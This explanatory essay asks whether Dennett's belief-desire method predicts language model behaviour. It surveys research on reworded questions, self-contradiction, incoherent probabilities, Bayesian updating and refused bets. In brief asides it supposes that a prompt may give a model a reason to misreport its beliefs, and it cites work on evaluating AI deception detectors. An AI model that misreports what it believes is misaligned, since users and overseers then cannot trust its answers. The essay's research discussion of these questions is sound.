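# Where belief-desire predictions of language model behavior break down

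## What does it mean to predict a language model from its beliefs and desires?

A language model is a program that writes text by calculating what is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do the agents that write software. Users mostly predict these systems the way they predict one another, by asking what the model thinks is going on, what it is trying to do, and what a sensible agent would do in its place. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this strategy the intentional stance. "Intentional" is used here in its technical sense of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. A belief-desire prediction is a forecast made this way, from the beliefs and desires someone attributes to a system and the assumption that it acts rationally.

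Such predictions are often right about language models, but they also fail, sometimes in ways that would be odd in a person. A model may change its answer when only the wording of the question changes, or recall that A is B but not that B is A. Whether these failures count against treating the model as a believer depends on what we should expect from the stance.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

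Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea through a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means using the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the electrical effects of each keystroke through to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett thought it would be pointless labor. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in.

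Taking the design stance means predicting a machine's behavior from how it is meant to work, without considering what it is made of. A player who knows the program can work out the machine's reply by following the program's instructions, as long as nothing malfunctions. For a language model, the design stance also includes what training has shaped the model to do.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. They could still work out the best move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the position on the board, and predict that the program would make it. This is the intentional stance. It relies on the same assumptions as the design stance, plus the assumption that the design is good. A weakness in the program will therefore make the prediction wrong even when the machine is working perfectly, and the intentional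 stance provides no way to tell where the weaknesses are.

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the strategy as a recipe:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a working rule, credit it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. The chess computer gets the rules and the position of every piece.
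3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds. For a person the list begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For the computer it begins with checkmate.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those desires in the light of those beliefs. The computer will leave your knight alone, because taking it leads to the loss of a rook.

The premise in step 1 is the rationality assumption. Dennett starts from the ideal that a system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and has no contradictory beliefs, then assumes less rationality as circumstances require. He and the philosopher Stephen Stich disagreed about how little rationality a system can have and still be said to have beliefs. The system can have false beliefs, but each needs an explanation of how it arose, usually from true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because a clever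 and honest friend told him it was true.

Predictions from beliefs and desires are coarse. A typical chess position offers many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and the stance often can't narrow the choice any further. A prediction also has to give the predictor new information. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is correct but useless, because everyone already knew it would and chose the belief and desire to fit. A predictor can rescue almost any failed prediction about a language model in the same way, by choosing new beliefs and desires to fit what the model did.

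### A method and a theory of belief

When Dennett called the computer an intentional system in 1971, he meant only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps people predict it, whether or not it "really" has them. A player who preferred to speak of "belief-analogues" would make the same predictions. By 1981 Dennett had gone further and claimed that any system people can predict well with this strategy is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer."

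That stronger view is interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Donald Davidson as well as Dennett. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behavior well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a close variant from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which requires instead that the hypothesis predict the system's actions "sufficiently well." Neither version specifies how good the explanation or prediction must be, which leaves room for much of the disagreement about language models.

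*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) calls interpretationism a "shallow" theory and contrasts it with "deep" theories, which hold that a belief is an internal state of a brain or processor that represents the world and feeds into decisions. The choice of theory affects what someone should conclude from a failed prediction. Someone who uses the stance only as a method tries another method. An interpretationist who sees enough failures has to conclude that the model doesn't have the belief. A deep theorist can reply that the model had the belief but something kept it from affecting the answer.

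Many researchers take no position on whether language models really have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder measure how well attributed beliefs predict a model's behavior without saying what a belief is. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs," which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Others, including the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, doubt that the language of belief suits these systems at all. The experiments in the coming sections directly test the method's predictions, but drawing conclusions from them about what models believe also requires a theory of belief.

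### How a language model produces an answer

What a model writes depends on its weights and on the text it is given. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the network turns input into output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers set them in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network on a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on sample exchanges and then on human rankings of its replies.

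After that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The model can seem to learn during a conversation because, as Frankish explains, the chat program stores the exchange and feeds all of it back, up to some limit, with each new message. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next word, including the developer's instructions, the earlier turns, and any files it has opened. Whatever the model picks up in a conversation is in the context, and a new conversation starts without it.

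The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question in the same context. A single surprising reply is weak evidence about what the model believes, and an experimenter who wants to show that something changed the answer has to compare many replies.

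Another question is what the beliefs would belong to. One candidate is the instance, which is a trained model together with one particular context, such as a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the instance from the base model and from the persona, a character whose views and manner the text expresses. Chalmers argues that people talk to something tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If beliefs belong to instances, conflicting answers in separate chats may be more like a disagreement between two people than like one person's inconsistent beliefs.

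### An ordinary success

Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant only that the date test has been failing since this morning. It is easy to predict what the assistant will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. It ought to believe that the test fails, that a recent change probably caused the failure, and that it can read the code. Although she never asked for a repair, the programmer evidently wants working code, so the assistant ought to want that too. We would therefore expect it to read the error message, open the function that the test checks, look for the fault, change something and run the test again. We would not expect it to redesign the login page or explain what a test is.

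Assistants behave like this often enough that programmers rely on it. The attribution also predicts what the assistant would have done in other circumstances. If the programmer had said that she removed the feature on purpose, a rational helper with the same desire would have deleted the test and left the function alone. The attribution doesn't predict which file the assistant opens first or how it words its report.

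Someone using the design stance can predict that the assistant will respond helpfully, because they know developers trained it to. Frankish argues that the design stance lets them predict little more than this. To predict which helpful response the assistant will give, they have to interpret the message as a meaningful request, and they are then already treating the model as having beliefs about what the words mean.

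Frankish illustrates the point with a conversation about Balzac. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered that the novelist had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It later answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that the bride was in Berdychiv, and that an imaginary admirer who wanted to see the town where her favorite author was married should go there. Attributing one belief to ChatGPT, that Balzac married in Berdychiv, predicts all of these answers. But the first answer was in the context when the model produced the later ones, so the series is evidence of consistency within one conversation and weaker evidence about what the weights store. In another trial, ChatGPT's answer was Paris. Frankish had varied his questions slightly between trials, and the sampling also varied, so we can't tell which caused the different answer.

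Desires are harder to attribute than beliefs. Frankish finds no basis for attributing needs to a model, and attributes to it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which each move is a reply that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two often lets one guess the third. Someone observing an animal can assume that it feels hunger and fear, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires may be in doubt, and in that case the action does not establish either. The failing test is an easy case partly because the request and the training together supply the desire.

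### Three kinds of misprediction

Dennett observed in 1971 that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise the information or goals we ascribed to them. We might suppose that they didn't hear, or that they don't know English. We doubt their rationality only after trying such revisions. In extreme cases we give up the intentional stance and predict from whatever patterns of response we have noticed, which is a kind of design stance. We can divide mispredictions of language models along similar lines.

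In cases of **misattribution**, the predictor ascribed the wrong belief or desire, and the model behaved sensibly given the ones it actually had. Smith and colleagues give the everyday example of a developer who notices that Gemini keeps going wrong because it "thinks" his project uses virtualenv when it actually uses poetry. (Both are tools for managing the software a Python project depends on.) He can still assume that Gemini is rational, and with the corrected attribution he knows to name the right tool in the prompt and try again.

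**Unused belief.** The model has the belief, but the belief doesn't guide its behavior. For example, a coding assistant might say that a function crashes on an empty list, then a few lines later write code that passes it an empty list. Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on an occasion. Millière and Buckner point out that performance can mislead because a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or succeed by exploiting shallow cues. So a claim that a belief went unused needs separate evidence of the belief, such as correct answers to other questions, because otherwise ignorance explains the failure just as well.

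**No stable attribution.** No single set of beliefs and desires fits all of the behavior. An assistant asked about a failing test might blame the test under one phrasing of the question and the function under another, and then make an edit that follows from neither answer. Dennett accepted that this sometimes happens with people, when they seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, and he held that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs they have. He took these cases to be local exceptions in people whose behavior otherwise fits a pattern of belief and desire, but the worry is that they may be common in language models. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that having a mind depends on both internal representations and dispositions to act, and Millière and Buckner note that answers which shift from prompt to prompt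 count against stable beliefs.

This division organizes the cases in the coming sections (reworded questions, contradictory answers, one-way recall, answers dropped under pushback and changes of character), though the evidence does not always show which kind a case belongs to. A new prompt may have changed what the model believes, invited it to play a role, or given it a reason to misreport, and Smith and colleagues warn that these are hard to tell apart. Misattribution is the easiest diagnosis to make, because a predictor with enough freedom in choosing beliefs and desires can make any behavior look rational after the fact, as with the lectern. A new attribution is useful only if it also predicts answers that were not used to choose it.

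## Does rewording a question change the answer?

Someone who believes Canberra is the capital of Australia will name it whether you ask "What is the capital of Australia?" or "Which city is Australia's capital?" Under the intentional stance, a language model that has a belief and wants to answer truthfully should likewise give the same answer to two wordings of one question, unless the wording carries information of its own. Paraphrase sensitivity, a change in a model's answers when only the wording changes, counts against this prediction.

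Rewording a question can change what it asks. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning that may differ in words and structure. Whether two sentences meet this definition can depend on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub. Wahle also repeats Gottlob Frege's example of a triangle in which lines a, b and c join each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. The point where a meets b is also the point where b meets c, but a rational person could fail to realize this and so answer a question differently depending on which description it used. Wording can also reveal what the asker thinks. Someone who asks "Isn't the shop closed on Sundays?" probably expects a yes, and a listener may reasonably take that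 into account. An experimenter therefore has to check that rewording didn't change the question before blaming a model for a changed answer.

People don't fully live up to the prediction either, as framing effects show, so an occasional change of answer doesn't rule out belief.

Experimenters normally test each wording in a fresh conversation so that the model can't repeat an earlier answer. Conflicting answers therefore come from separate instances, which may not share beliefs. But the conflict still means that a user can't predict the model's answer to one wording from its answer to another.

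### Telling wording from chance

Random sampling alone can change a model's answer, so different answers are evidence that rewording matters only if they vary more between wordings than across repeats of the same wording.

Suppose an experimenter writes ten phrasings of a yes-or-no question and asks each of them ten times. Model A and Model B both answer "yes" 60 times out of 100. Model A gives six yeses and four noes to every phrasing. Model B always says yes to six of the phrasings and never says yes to the other four. If we count yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the hundred answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. That total is the sum of the average variance within a phrasing and the variance between the phrasings' own averages:

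| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within phrasings | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variance between phrasings | 0 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.24 |

For Model B, six phrasings have an average of 1, which is 0.4 above the overall average, and four have an average of 0, which is 0.6 below it. The variance between phrasings is therefore 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Only Model B is sensitive to paraphrase. A forecast of Model A's answers based on one phrasing holds for all the others, although Model A isn't an ideal believer, since a person who thought "yes" somewhat more likely than "no" would say yes every time. An observer who tried only the six phrasings that Model B answers with "yes" would attribute a firm belief to it and be wrong about the other four every time.

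With ten replies per phrasing, Model A would not always give exactly six yeses. The count would have a standard deviation of about 1.5, so four yeses to one phrasing and eight to another would be unremarkable. Many experimenters avoid this variation by using greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token, so the model gives the same reply on every repeat. But greedy decoding hides the size of an effect. A rewording that lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% reverses the answer, just as one that lowers it from 99% to 1% does.

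Averaging over many questions can also hide paraphrase sensitivity. If a rewording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the model's score stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that, on average, 54% of the variability in four models' results on individual test items came from the interaction between phrasing and item, meaning a phrasing that helped with one item hurt with another. The share was above 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every item. This makes the design stance less useful as a fallback, because a predictor can't correct the forecast with a simple rule such as "this model does badly with long questions."

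### Early findings and the scoring objection

Sadrieh recounts three early studies that found large effects from changes in wording or formatting. Sclar and colleagues used a method called FormatSpread, which changes only incidental formatting such as spacing, capital letters and the characters between parts of a prompt, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that a change of paraphrase could change which model came out ahead. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 Meta model, which scored 9% with its worst prompt.

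Those gaps are between the best and worst prompts, so they grow as an experimenter tries more prompts. Even so, a model that is right about half the time under one prompt and a tenth of the time under another seems unlikely to have stable beliefs. The Llama 2 results also gave no sign that larger models vary less across prompts, since the spread was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion one.

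But some of the instability came from the scoring. A program that marks answers by looking for the letter "B" will mark a model wrong if the model writes out the correct option instead, and a small change to the instructions can make a model switch between the two styles. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity came from such problems. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. They scored the results with the usual automatic methods and also with a second language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

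On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark where the conventional scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, both methods found similarly little sensitivity to the template.

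Hua and colleagues conclude that score differences between wordings may come more from the scoring method than from the models. They make a good case for average scores, but their own human check shows that the conclusion doesn't extend to single answers. Annotators read replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the model was right under every template or wrong under every template for only 73% of the questions. Gemma-2's average score on ARC-Challenge barely moved, yet it answered 14% of the sampled ARC questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

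The higher figure on GPQA may be partly compatible with belief-desire prediction. A person who doesn't know an answer will guess, and might guess differently the next time. If the model switches answers mostly on questions where it has no belief to report, a predictor can expect the switches, provided there is some way to identify those questions.

Measuring a model's probabilities directly doesn't give clearer evidence of what it believes. Instead of having the model write an answer, many benchmarks compute the probability it assigns to the text of each option and count the most probable option as its choice. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) argue that this method measures how familiar the wording is as well as what the model knows. They trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that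 both had access to the same facts. On an easier set of science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points when its choices were determined by the options' probabilities. When the models had to write out their answers, the two scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

As a remedy, ParaEval gives every option up to six wordings and scores it by the most probable one. Using the maximum rather than the average suits a test of stored knowledge, where the aim is to find out whether the model knows a fact in any form. But someone using the intentional stance needs the belief to show up in the wordings that people actually use. If a model produces a fact under only one of six wordings, ParaEval counts it as known, but it is a poor basis for predicting the model's behavior.

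### Rewording factual questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of rewording itself in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions on science, common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects, leaving the answer options and their order unchanged. They then gave the original questions and the paraphrases to 34 models with greedy decoding, so random token sampling can't explain the differences in answers.

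On average, a model chose the same option for all six versions of a question 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark. When its answer changed, it usually chose only two different options. It chose three or four for fewer than 6% of the questions on any benchmark.

Consistent answers alone did not show that a model knew the science. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Six of the weakest had almost identical scores on every benchmark, close to the 25% expected from guessing. We would see this if they picked the same option for every question. Someone could predict every answer from such a model without attributing any belief about science to it. Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.79, as we would expect if better models hold more beliefs that stay the same when a question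 is reworded.

Most models also scored higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 tested on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions during training. If so, a right answer to the original question was weak evidence of a belief about the subject, and the predictor's mistake was to attribute the belief in the first place. The evidence for this suspicion is thin, though. Lower scores on the paraphrases were somewhat more common on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but the trend was not statistically significant.

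The study's main weakness is its paraphrases. GPT-4o mini wrote all of them, and Lunardi and colleagues list manual checks as future work, so some answers may have changed for good reason, because the paraphrase changed the meaning of the question. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the averages include some very weak models.

Paraphrases written to cause errors are a harsher test. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make another model answer wrongly. A separate language model checked the meaning, and paraphrases that failed the check earned no reward. The results cover only questions that the tested model had answered correctly in the original wording. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, got 4% to 10% of these questions wrong when given a single paraphrase, depending on the question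 set and the size of the model that wrote the paraphrases. When given five paraphrases of each question, it answered at least one wrongly for 12% to 26% of the questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, the five-paraphrase figure was 71% to 87%.

These percentages probably overstate how often rewording makes a model miss a fact it knows, because they also count lucky first guesses, and the model's next guess may well be wrong. Still, at least nine in ten of GPT-5's correct answers stayed correct after a single paraphrase by a writer trained to elicit wrong ones. A user who attributes a factual belief to GPT-5 after one correct answer will usually predict its answer to a rewording correctly, but will do much worse with a small model.

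Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can lower the performance of newer frontier models too. The drop was as large as 12% on Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark by Romanou and colleagues that Janeiro and colleagues cite.

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the related prompts in a family. The best of the five reached 92.4% on this stricter measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal,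 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The fall from 97% to 86% does not isolate the effect of rewording. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The prompts in a family can also differ in their objects or layout, as Faisal describes. And 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where a model may misread the picture. Many of these look like misattribution, one of the three kinds of misprediction, because the predictor credited the model with seeing something it hadn't seen.

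The exam bears on Dennett's working rule that a system believes the relevant truths within its reach. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four tries, so the exam is weak evidence of how often models get easy questions wrong in general. It does show that an answer being obvious to people is an unreliable guide to whether a model will give it every time. The top five models could all solve something in every family, but not consistently.

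### Opinions and value judgments

Questions about politics or values often have no right answer to keep a model's replies consistent, so rewording should change those replies more easily than it changes replies to factual questions. Röttger and colleagues argued this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a study of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that researchers had been using to place models on a political map. Most of those researchers had forced the models to choose among the test's fixed options. Röttger and colleagues found that the models' answers changed when the models weren't forced to choose, when they were forced in a different way, and when the statements were paraphrased. A political outlook inferred from one version of the questionnaire may therefore predict little beyond the model's answers to that version.

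Newer results on paraphrase look very different. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with people to test whether models can stand in for human survey respondents. On a set of value questions, people gave matching answers across paraphrases about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so 100% of the time. This consistency is a defect in a substitute for survey respondents, because real respondents vary more. But if a model's answers follow from the values attributed to it, rewording a question should not change them, and by this measure the models fit that prediction better than people do.

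Reversing the order of the options also changes a question without changing its meaning, and models differ in how much this affects their answers. When interviewers reversed the options in an American election survey question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing one of the answers fell by 4.4 points. The same reversal shifted the OpenAI and Qwen models' answers by half a point or less and left Scout's unchanged, but it shifted the Mistral model's by 10.6 points. Predictions that treat all models as equally steady will therefore be wrong for some of them. Agreement across paraphrases also doesn't answer the other half of Röttger and colleagues' challenge, which concerned the gap between a forced choice and an answer in the model's own words.

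Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested rewording on choices that involve values, and their results can be compared with chance. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, describes situations in which a person or animal is in little danger but an object is about to be damaged. In one, a Labrador is standing in five centimeters of water and an e-book reader has just fallen in beside it. The model has to choose which to deal with first. To test whether phrasing affected the results, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite all 285 prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as equivalent and natural. They checked 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no changes of meaning. Four models then answered each rewrite four times.

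Rewording the prompts made little difference to how often each model chose the person or animal first overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 14.7% of replies to the original prompts and 11.7% of replies to the rewrites. GLM 5.3 Flash went from 17.4% to 19.5%, and Kimi K3 from 16.7% to 15.7%. Jev 1.13, a model built to make structured decisions, fell from 78.6% to 73.0%. None of these changes was statistically reliable, but the uncertainty for Jev was wide enough that the real shift could have been ten points or more. Because the comparison uses overall rates, changes in opposite directions on different prompts could also have canceled out.

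Models often change their answers even when the wording stays the same. When given each original prompt four times, DeepSeek and Kimi each made conflicting choices on 35% of the prompts, and GLM on 38%. An experimenter who asked each version only once would have seen many answers change and might have blamed the rewording. These three models look more like Model A than Model B, since much of their inconsistency appears between repeats of the same wording. They were running at their lowest thinking settings, where a model does little or no reasoning before it answers. At its highest setting, DeepSeek made conflicting choices on only 10% of the prompts.

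## Do a model's answers, bets and choices fit together?

Rewording a question tests one belief twice, but most predictions depend on several beliefs. If an assistant says that a ferry leaves at nine and takes two hours, we expect it to say that the ferry arrives at eleven and to advise against booking a table on the far side for half past ten. The rationality assumption lets a predictor work out one of these answers from the others.

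In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: it obeys logic and the rules of probability, stays the same when someone rephrases the sentence, and extends to combinations. A method that detects belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins the two.
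- Uniformity: it takes the same form across subjects, so a method that works on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write. If researchers alter the internal state that stands for "umbrellas help keep people dry," the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

A system can meet each standard to varying degrees, and meeting one alone proves little. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity and reports whether the model takes a sentence to be true. The probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. It had detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

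Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network because they doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs. An experimenter can pay a person for good bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. Most experimenters still work with outputs, and we can apply the same standards to outputs more loosely. A model may then fail because of how it reports a belief or what it wants, even if the belief meets the standards.

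### Contradictions

An agent that asserts both a claim and its denial fails the coherence standard. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested a related requirement, that models accept what follows from their other answers. Someone who says that whales are mammals and that mammals breathe air should also say that whales breathe air. Larger Claude and Mistral models were somewhat more coherent, but Claude 1.2 was an exception to this trend and the most coherent of all.

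*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested for direct contradictions by asking a model the same question many times. The questions left no room for ambiguity or indifference, either of which might otherwise explain a change of answer. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. The exceptions were "model organisms," which are models that researchers train further on a narrow set of examples to study an unusual trait. These often took incompatible positions on AI safety and on their own capacity for introspection.

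A frontier model's single answer to a clear factual question therefore usually predicts whether it will later assert the opposite. For many model organisms, a single answer predicts this poorly, which matters because researchers use model organisms to draw conclusions about other models.

### Probabilities that don't add up

A model can avoid flat contradiction and still give probabilities that can't all be right, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one. If two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens must equal the sum of their probabilities.

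The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability if and only if nobody can place bets against it that are sure to make money. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turned the theorem into a test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave 15 models the recent daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, asking each question in a fresh session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the models' answers.

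In one unusually bad case, the model gave 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each of the first two for a total of about 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on the third for about 0.2722. If the stock makes a small move, the payouts cancel. Otherwise, no bet pays out. The bettor keeps about 0.0111 in both cases.

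The same figure measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Here, shifting each of the three probabilities by 1.1 percentage points would remove the conflict. The figure averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so a shift of about 0.2 percentage points would usually have been enough. For Mistral Small 3.2, it averaged 0.199, or about 20 points. Someone predicting a model's behavior from its beliefs can ignore a discrepancy of 0.2 points, but one of 20 points makes it unclear which belief to attribute to the model.

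More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

Irrelevant remarks from the user made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Mentioning having had coffee that morning raised incoherence, and expressing optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% raised it most. Incoherence could rise tenfold, though only from 0.2 to two percentage points. Random sampling explained little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repeats.

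When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in one query, the incoherence almost vanished. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise distinguishes coherence across conversations from the weaker coherence within one. Andrews and Sarkar's result fits the idea that beliefs belong to instances, with each context producing its own coherent set. But it could also arise because a model given all the questions together can make its probabilities consistent, whatever it would have produced for each question separately.

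A change of role might excuse some disagreement between contexts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends testing coherence within one role, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. A change of role can't excuse disagreement among the stock forecasts, because every session gave the model the same instruction to act as a forecaster.

### Taking in new evidence

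A rational agent's probabilities should also change by the right amount when evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having diabetes and rates a certain test result as twice as likely in people with diabetes as in people without it. By Bayes's theorem, the result changes the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a probability of about 46%. If the model answers 80% when given the result, that answer is inconsistent with its earlier estimates.

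Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, ran this test on seven models from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. They randomly split the measurements in each patient record into two groups. They asked each model for the probability of diabetes given the first group, then revealed the second group and asked again. They also asked how likely the second group of measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used those answers to calculate what the second probability should have been.

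The direct answers were far from the calculated ones. The average squared difference ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to typical gaps of 24 and 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer was also a less accurate prediction of the actual diagnosis than the first, although the model had more information by then. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether their coherence standard should cover changes over time, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires any particular way of updating beliefs.

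The test may overstate the problem for models that reason before they answer, because Pal and colleagues took each probability of diabetes from the probabilities the model gave to the one-letter replies "T" and "F." The likelihood of a full set of measurements is also hard to estimate, even for a doctor who can diagnose the patient.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of having models take in evidence. It measures how far the models deviate from a Bayesian update, which it calls the "information processing gap." Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places, so reasoning correctly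 from it gives worse results.

This complicates belief-desire prediction, which usually works out what follows from the beliefs a model reports, because the model's direct answer may draw on knowledge that those beliefs leave out. In the diabetes test, however, the calculated probability beat the direct answer for six of the seven models, so neither is always the better guide to what a model has learned. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) provides some evidence that the gap shrinks as models improve. It found that larger and more capable pretrained models update more coherently.

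### The refused bet

Suppose a model estimates that an event is 60% likely, then declines a bet that wins 2 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so an agent that believed the 60% estimate and wanted to maximize its average winnings would accept.

One reading is that the model has no belief about the event, and "60%" was just a plausible reply to the question. Another is that it believes the event is 60% likely but is averse to risk. To refuse this bet, it would have to count each unit lost as more than three times as important as each unit won. A third is that the model has a belief, but its stated probabilities don't match the ones it acts on, so it says "60%" when it acts on a lower probability. The bet breaks even at a probability of one third, so a model that didn't mind risk would refuse it only if it acted on a probability below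 that.

The explanations can also combine. A model that acted on a probability of 50% would refuse if losses counted slightly more than twice as much as gains. A single refusal therefore can't settle the matter, but a second bet can help. Suppose the experimenter offers the same stakes on drawing a red ball from an urn that contains 60 red balls and 40 blue ones:

| Reading | What would explain the refusal | Prediction for the urn bet |
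|---|---|---|
| No belief | "60%" has no connection with the model's choices | None |
| Risk aversion | Each unit lost counts more than three times as much as each unit won | Declines |
| Scale is off | The model acts on a probability below one third | Accepts |

The readings also differ on which standard the model fails. If the model has no belief, it fails the use standard, because nothing corresponding to the stated probability guides its choice. If it is risk-averse, it fails no standard, and the predictor attributed the wrong desire to it. If its scale is inaccurate, its belief guides its choice, but the stated number measures that belief poorly.

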